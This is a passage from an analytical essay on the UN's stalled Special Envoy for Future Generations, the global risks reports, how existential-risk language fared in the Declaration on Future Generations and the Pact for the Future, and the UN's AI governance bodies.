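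Money was the obstacle. IISD reported that in December 2024 governments approved $2.9 million and seven new posts to start work on the whole Pact in 2025, though Guterres had asked for $8.5 million. The UN's total budget for 2025 was $3.7 billion. In March 2025 Guterres launched UN80, a programme of reform and cost-cutting.

The first United Nations budget proposal for 2026 nevertheless included regular funding for an envoy's office. Officials had prepared most of that proposal before UN80 began, as Guterres explained in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Fifth Committee on the revised estimates*. Adam Day writes in the United Nations University's *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80* that a budget committee led by member states rejected the new post in June 2025, and that the proposed budget "no longer includes" it. Tilbury gives the same account but lists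 Day's article among her sources, so hers is not independent evidence.

The office was probably in the first proposal and dropped in the revision, which would make Day's account consistent with the budget document. The revised United Nations proposal reduced the request to 11,594 posts and $3.24 billion, and a new office that governments had just turned down would have been easy to cut.

The UN's official tracker for this promise, *Paragraph 32(a)*, lists the job description and budget proposals as "completed", with a deadline of 31 July 2025, and ready "for consideration when relevant". The appointment is "temporarily on hold, pending further decisions by Member States". Guterres had presented the appointment in 2023 as his own decision, but it now depends on governments that had only taken note of it. He could still legally have named someone, but he had no budget for the post.

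In the meantime, UN officials and some governments have built partial substitutes. Guterres's office is charged with setting up a network of focal points, staff in each UN agency responsible for future generations, and planned the network's first meeting for early 2026. Jamaica and the Netherlands have convened a Group of Friends of Future Generations to press other governments to act.

Tilbury, a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar, argues that institutions change through this kind of work, and she may be right about bureaucracies. Focal points can do much of the foresight work inside the UN that Guterres wanted from the envoy, and the Group of Friends can help countries learn from each other. But nobody has the job of publicly telling an agency or a government that it is neglecting people not yet born. The outcome so far is close to that of the 2013 report, after which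 coordination inside the UN went ahead without an envoy.

### Appoint now or wait?

Supporters have argued that a crisis makes the envoy more urgent. Day argues that UN80 began with a search for cuts of about 20% and never had a vision of what the UN is for. He says an envoy could supply one by asking what kind of organisation would best handle the largest risks to coming generations. The envoy could also help governments choose among thousands of old mandates, and speak up for small countries and young people who felt left out. Cutting human rights work saves money this year, but Day expects any resulting erosion of rights to cost far more later. He concedes that an envoy could not make governments more ambitious or directly influence the budget talks.

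The post has support among campaigners and some diplomats. In September 2025, more than 70 organisations and 150 individuals called for an appointment that year in *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, an open letter from the School of International Futures (SOIF), a group that promotes foresight in government. SOIF's summary of a July 2025 meeting of diplomats and UN officials, *The DFG and the UN80 Initiative* (2025), records a "reaffirmation" of the envoy's importance. About thirty governments attended, but their attendance doesn't show that they agreed with the organisers' summary.

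SOIF also addresses the cost, saying that "philanthropic support exists to fund the post", but it names no donor or amount. If the offer is real, governments would pay nothing for an envoy with a small staff, which would remove the simplest reason for delay.

However, governments declined to pay for this post, and some would see private funding as a way around that decision. The envoy, who is supposed to represent people with no voice, would also have to explain why a few foundations were paying for the post. Public rules about who gives and how much could reduce that problem, and so could a fixed term ending with the 2028 review, when governments would decide whether to take over the cost.

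One argument for waiting is fairness to UN staff, who would see a new senior office open while their colleagues lose their jobs. Another is that the envoy's only real source of authority would be the Secretary-General's backing, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. An envoy he appointed that December would start work under a successor who had not chosen them.

Waiting to appoint an envoy now looks right, although it didn't in 2025. Much of Day's argument was about steering UN80, but governments already had the main proposals when he made it. On 31 March 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on how it creates and reviews mandates, and Tilbury reports that this did not lead to an appointment either. The best remaining reason for an envoy is the 2028 review, because somebody has to find out what governments have done and press the ones that have done little. An appointment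 in early 2027 would leave more than a year for that.

It is unclear whether anyone will be in a position to create the envoy's post. A candidate for Secretary-General needs at least nine votes in the Security Council and no veto from a permanent member, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the tenth straw poll, on 30 November, with 11 votes in favour, but two permanent members opposed her. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports that the Council still had not agreed on anyone on 4 December, and that some diplomats speculated that a senior UN official might have to act as caretaker from January. A caretaker would have little reason to create a post that governments have already refused to fund.

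## Foresight and the risks to human survival, including from technology

Guterres complained in the brief that governments make most major decisions without regard for the long term, even though scientists can predict long-term effects better than ever. But governments have long used population forecasts to plan pensions, and some now use them for school and health budgets. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also gives ministers regular summaries of climate science. Guterres wanted the UN to use this kind of evidence for all its key policies.

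### From data to a changed decision

The United Nations brief implies a four-step process. Analysts gather long-range data on population, climate and technology. Officials use the data to estimate how a proposed policy would affect people born decades from now. If the estimated effects are bad, those in charge change the policy. Someone then keeps checking the results, because forecasts go wrong and later governments lose interest.

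For gathering knowledge, Guterres listed a scientific advisory mechanism, a regular report on global risks and the Futures Lab network, which helps UN agencies use foresight. To estimate the effects of the decisions most likely to have long-term consequences, he mentioned "future impact assessments" or "generational tests". For checking results, he suggested intergenerational solidarity indices. Such an index might combine measures like carbon emissions and child mortality into one score for how well a country treats future generations.

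None of these tools can force anyone to change a decision. The envoy was supposed to push for such changes, but without the power to require them.

Guterres gave no worked example of a generational test. In an invented example, a city is building drains in 2030 for a district that people will live in until 2120. Small drains cost $100 million and need replacing at the same price in 2060 and 2090. Large drains cost $130 million and last all 90 years. If the city discounts future costs at 6% a year, the small drains come to about $120 million and look cheaper.

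A generational test would show that, with the small drains, residents before 2060 save $30 million and each of the next two generations pays $100 million. The city could offset those later costs by investing the $30 million. At 6% a year, it would grow to about $172 million by 2060, enough to replace the drains then and, if the remainder stayed invested, again in 2090. The small drains are therefore fair to later residents only if the city saves the money. The test might lead the city to build the large drains or to set up a protected fund, which an auditor could check every ten years.

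Impact assessments are difficult in practice because nobody knows how much it will rain in 2090, for example, and officials who want a project can choose assumptions that favor it. It therefore matters who does the assessment and whether anyone has to respond to a bad result. In the Declaration on Future Generations, governments promised to promote "forward-looking, evidence-based impact assessments" but did not settle either question.

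### What the global risks reports measure

Several of the tools exist. Guterres created a Scientific Advisory Board in August 2023, and the Futures Lab has written scenarios of how the world might look by 2050. The UN has also published two global risks reports, although governments left the proposal for such reports out of the Declaration. These reports are the best evidence so far of what the tools can do.

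For the first *Global Risk Report*, the United Nations (2024) surveyed 1,111 people in 136 countries between February and May 2024. They included officials, campaigners, business people and risk experts, and 46% were from Europe or North America. Respondents rated how likely each of 28 risks was to harm a large part of humanity by 2050, and how severe the harm would be. The UN combined the two ratings into a score for importance and released the results in July 2025. Inaction on climate change ranked first, large-scale pollution second and false information third. A new pandemic ranked 12th, weapons of mass destruction 16th, and AI and other frontier technologies 17th.

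In the title of IISD's *Inaugural report identifies AI, frontier tech as top risks in 2025-2031*, "top risks" refers to when respondents expected harm to start. Some 42% expected AI and frontier technologies to start causing serious harm within one to seven years, the highest share for any risk in that period. Most respondents may still have thought other risks were more important.

The UN also asked how well international institutions could identify, reduce and mitigate each risk. On a seven-point scale, 24 of the 28 risks averaged between 4.0 and 4.6, which is too close together to support much of a ranking. Each respondent rated only five randomly chosen risks, so each risk received about 200 ratings at most, and a gap of 0.1 between two risks could easily be due to chance.

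A bigger problem for assessing risks to human survival is that the survey's severity scale stopped at "extremely severe impact". Someone who expected a war to kill fifty million people and someone who expected it to kill everyone could both give it a seven. The UN defined the AI risk broadly, as adverse effects on societies and ecosystems, and its examples were inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation. Extinction would fit the definition, but respondents had no way to report that they had it in mind.

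The UN published its second report in September 2026, after surveying 1,300 people in 155 countries. According to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026), 36% of respondents expected a large-scale war within a year, and 76% within seven years. AI ranked 24th of the 28 risks in how prepared international institutions were to deal with it. The United Nations summary reports that concern about AI rose sharply, while pandemics and biological risks fell more in perceived importance than any other risk. It links this fall to the six years since COVID-19.

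That fall is a good reason not to use the surveys to set priorities. A new pandemic didn't become much less likely just because people had stopped thinking about the last one. Foresight is supposed to correct for fading memories, and a survey of people's impressions mostly reflects them. In the Blavatnik School of Government paper that the brief cites, Thomas Hale, Finlay Moorhouse, Toby Ord and Anne-Marie Slaughter used COVID-19 to show what this kind of neglect costs. By their figures, the world spent perhaps $20 billion a year on pandemic preparedness in the 2010s, and projections of the economic damage from COVID-19 run to more than $50 trillion.

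The UN could improve on its survey with expertise it has already used. When the UN was choosing the 28 risks, the Pardee Center at the University of Denver reviewed the research on each candidate and estimated how likely it was to happen by 2050. Estimates like these, with the reasoning behind them and a separate figure for the worst outcomes, would be more useful than another ranking. The survey still has some value, since politicians respond to what people worry about.

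### Has any of this changed a decision?

In the first risks report, Guterres promised to immediately create a team on false information, finish procedures for responding to complex global shocks by December 2025, and publish a second report by December 2026. He published the second report about three months early. Dawn's *UN risk report warns world is unprepared for future crises* reported that the UN's communications department had begun to assess how false information affects the organisation's work.

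These are modest changes to the UN's own work, and one of the three promises was to write another report. The work on false information also responds to a present problem, since 84% of respondents thought false information was already spreading. Gathering knowledge is easier than getting governments to act on it, and there is no clear example of a government changing a policy because one of the UN's tools showed that the policy would harm people not yet born. The tools are new, so this is weak evidence that they can't work.

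### Where the language of survival came from

In the brief, Guterres wrote about whether humanity would survive, as well as about better planning. He listed poor management of "extinction-level threats" among many ways people today could harm future generations. He asked governments to recognise "an era of existential threats" and to commit to "the continued existence of humanity".

The oldest source for this is Article 3 of the 1997 UNESCO declaration, under which present generations should strive for the "maintenance and perpetuation of humankind". Guterres cited that article and the next two, on protecting life on Earth and the environment. He wanted governments to commit to these goals, which is a firmer promise than UNESCO's members had made when they agreed only to strive for them.

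The more immediate source was the *Elements Paper for the Declaration for Future Generations* of September 2022 (Brandt and Prasad, 2022). Guterres quoted its statement that present generations must "halt and prevent developments that could threaten the survival of future generations", with climate change, conflict and new technologies as examples. He also took from it some states' suggestion that a declaration should cover "identifying, managing and monitoring global existential risks". In their cover letter, Brandt and Prasad reported 75 written submissions and admitted that they had lacked the time and space to do them justice, so it is hard to tell how many governments wanted this language.

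*Future Thinking and Future Generations*, a background paper for *Our Common Agenda*, had already warned that governments had neglected extreme risks other than environmental ones. It recommended investing in assessments of global risks.

Hale and his co-authors give the fullest argument. They define existential risks as those that threaten to "permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential to continue a desirable existence". Examples include extinction and a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover. The damage must be permanent, so a war that killed a tenth of humanity would be a catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors could eventually rebuild.

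"To Think and Act for Future Generations" argues that governments should plan for risks to human survival even when they are unlikely, much as people wear a seat belt on every drive. Small yearly risks also add up. If the chance of a catastrophe is p every year, the chance of at least one in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A yearly risk of one in a thousand is easy to ignore during a single term of office, but comes to about 9.5% over a century.

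They also explain why countries acting alone will do too little. Suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion and prevents $20 billion of expected harm, spread evenly over the world's population. A country with 1% of the world's people would receive $200 million of that benefit, so it would lose money by paying alone. People not yet born would benefit too, but they can't contribute. The brief omits this strong reason for the UN to be involved. Guterres didn't define existential risk either.

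The brief defines "future-proofing" as making institutions and their policies better able "to enhance the long-term survival of humanity" by taking account of future generations' interests and dealing with extreme risks. The definition is important because most officials would take "future-proof" to mean only that a policy will last. An endnote cites the work of the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank in Geneva, as one example of how to develop the idea. The institute's framework includes representing future people, anticipating what might happen and evaluating the results.

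### Too few threats, or too many?

The G77 and China objected to the list of existential threats in the draft elements paper. Khan told the two ambassadors that the three threats they had listed did not reflect the group's suggestions and were not "the sole challenges facing our world". The three were probably climate change, conflict and new technologies, the examples that Guterres later quoted from the final paper.

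Khan's complaint is only partly convincing as a criticism of the list itself. Hunger and poverty do enormous harm, but they don't threaten to end humanity, and calling every serious problem existential would make the word useless. The complaint is stronger as a criticism of priorities. A diplomat from a poor country could accept that AI or a nuclear war might kill everyone and still object to a paper that discussed those dangers without mentioning hunger.

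By contrast, Hale and his co-authors had recommended a short declaration and warned against a long list of "parochial interests and pet issues". They proposed only four subjects: sustainability, emerging technology, existential risks and long-term development. The last might have met some of the G77's concerns. Governments instead agreed on thirteen commitments, which did not include human survival.

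### What governments adopted

The words "existential", "catastrophic" and "extinction" do not appear in the Declaration. They were not in the United Nations zero draft of March 2024 either, so governments did not remove them during the negotiations. Peace Child International complained in its *Commentary on the Zero Draft* that most of the commitments had "little, if anything, to do with the existential threats faced by Future Generations".

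The negotiations weakened the draft's language about risk. In the zero draft, governments recognised that current risks, if unaddressed, would "compound harm to future generations", and that these risks were more foreseeable than in the past. Rev.1 omitted both statements. In the adopted text, governments recognise only "opportunities, challenges and risks faced by present generations", which is odd in a declaration about future generations. The reference to foreseeability would have been useful because governments have less excuse for harm they could foresee.

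"Future-proof" stayed in the drafts a little longer. The United Nations text for Rev.1 still called for "evidence-based and future-proof decision-making", but Rev.2 kept only "evidence-based". The drafts had never included Guterres's definition of the term, so the deletion probably made little difference.

The Declaration comes closest to addressing human survival in its promise to invest in preparing for "future global shocks, crises and challenges" and to use foresight to avoid and mitigate risks. Avoiding risks could include preventing existential ones. But a "shock" is usually something a society recovers from. Emergency supplies and response plans help with such events but would be useless after extinction. A government could keep the promise by preparing for floods and financial crises while doing nothing about existential risks.

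Governments used stronger words in the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024). The zero draft, from January 2024, warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". By July, the United Nations (2024) draft had dropped "potentially" and described a growing range of such risks. In the adopted Pact, governments say they face "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". They adopted the Pact on the same day as the Declaration, so a general dislike of the word "existential" can't explain why the Declaration lacks it.

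The July draft warned of "tipping irreversibly" into persistent crisis and breakdown. In the adopted Pact, governments also removed "irreversibly", though they kept the term "existential". Under Hale and his co-authors' definition, permanence distinguishes an existential risk from other disasters, so the deleted word was the one closest to the term's meaning.

The sentence in the Pact describes a danger but does not commit anyone to preventing it. A campaigner can still quote the sentence to a government that denies there is a problem. Guterres had wanted a commitment to the continued existence of humanity, which would have let the campaigner also ask what the government was doing about the problem. The same opening section of the Pact calls poverty "the greatest global challenge", which is close to what Khan had asked for in 2022.

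### Technology and AI

The text of the brief mentions AI only once, in an annex that lists UNESCO's 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Elsewhere Guterres wrote about "emerging technologies" in general and suggested "the safe development of technology" as an issue for the declaration. Hale and his co-authors had been more specific, writing that the most concerning risks might come from advanced biotechnology and, in particular, from powerful AI systems not aligned with human values. Guterres may have said so little about AI because he planned a separate brief on digital technology, which he published in May 2023.

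Early drafts of the Declaration kept the Secretary-General's emphasis on safety. The zero draft described "safe, secure and trustworthy technology" as necessary, and Rev.1 added "ethical". The United Nations text for Rev.2 kept that wording but marked it as a placeholder, so the drafters evidently expected to change it. In the United Nations text for Rev.3, governments would instead promote "the responsible and ethical use of science, technology and innovation", and the adopted Declaration kept this wording.

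The difference matters for dangerous technology. If an AI system has to be safe, the company that builds it has to work on its safety before anyone uses it. A principle of responsible use mainly concerns what people do with the system afterwards, so it offers less protection against a system that causes harm even when its users are careful. Hale and his co-authors were most worried about this kind of risk.

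Rev.3 also changed the commitment on technology. Earlier drafts would have committed governments to reducing the "associated risks" of new technologies "in a constructive and safe manner", as outlined in the Pact and the Global Digital Compact. Rev.3 removed the references to safety and the Compact. The adopted commitment still mentions "associated risks" but does not specify them.

Governments addressed AI in the Global Digital Compact, which they negotiated separately and adopted, alongside the Declaration on Future Generations, as an annex to the Pact for the Future. The United Nations' *About the Pact* calls the Compact the first comprehensive global framework for digital governance, and its commitments include governing AI. This division was reasonable because a short declaration about all future people was a poor place for detailed rules on one technology. But it left the Declaration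 without any example of a technology that could threaten those people's existence.

The Compact called for a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue about governing it, and General Assembly resolution 79/325 set the terms for both in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence every year without prescribing policies. The dialogue brings governments and others together each year to discuss AI, and its first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026. Both cover only non-military uses. They resemble the first part of the process in Guterres's brief, in which experts supply knowledge and governments discuss it, but no government has to act on it.

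On 23 November 2026, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Independent oversight would go well beyond what the panel and the dialogue can do, so governments would have to agree to it. Guterres's term ends less than six weeks after the call, which leaves his successor to persuade them.
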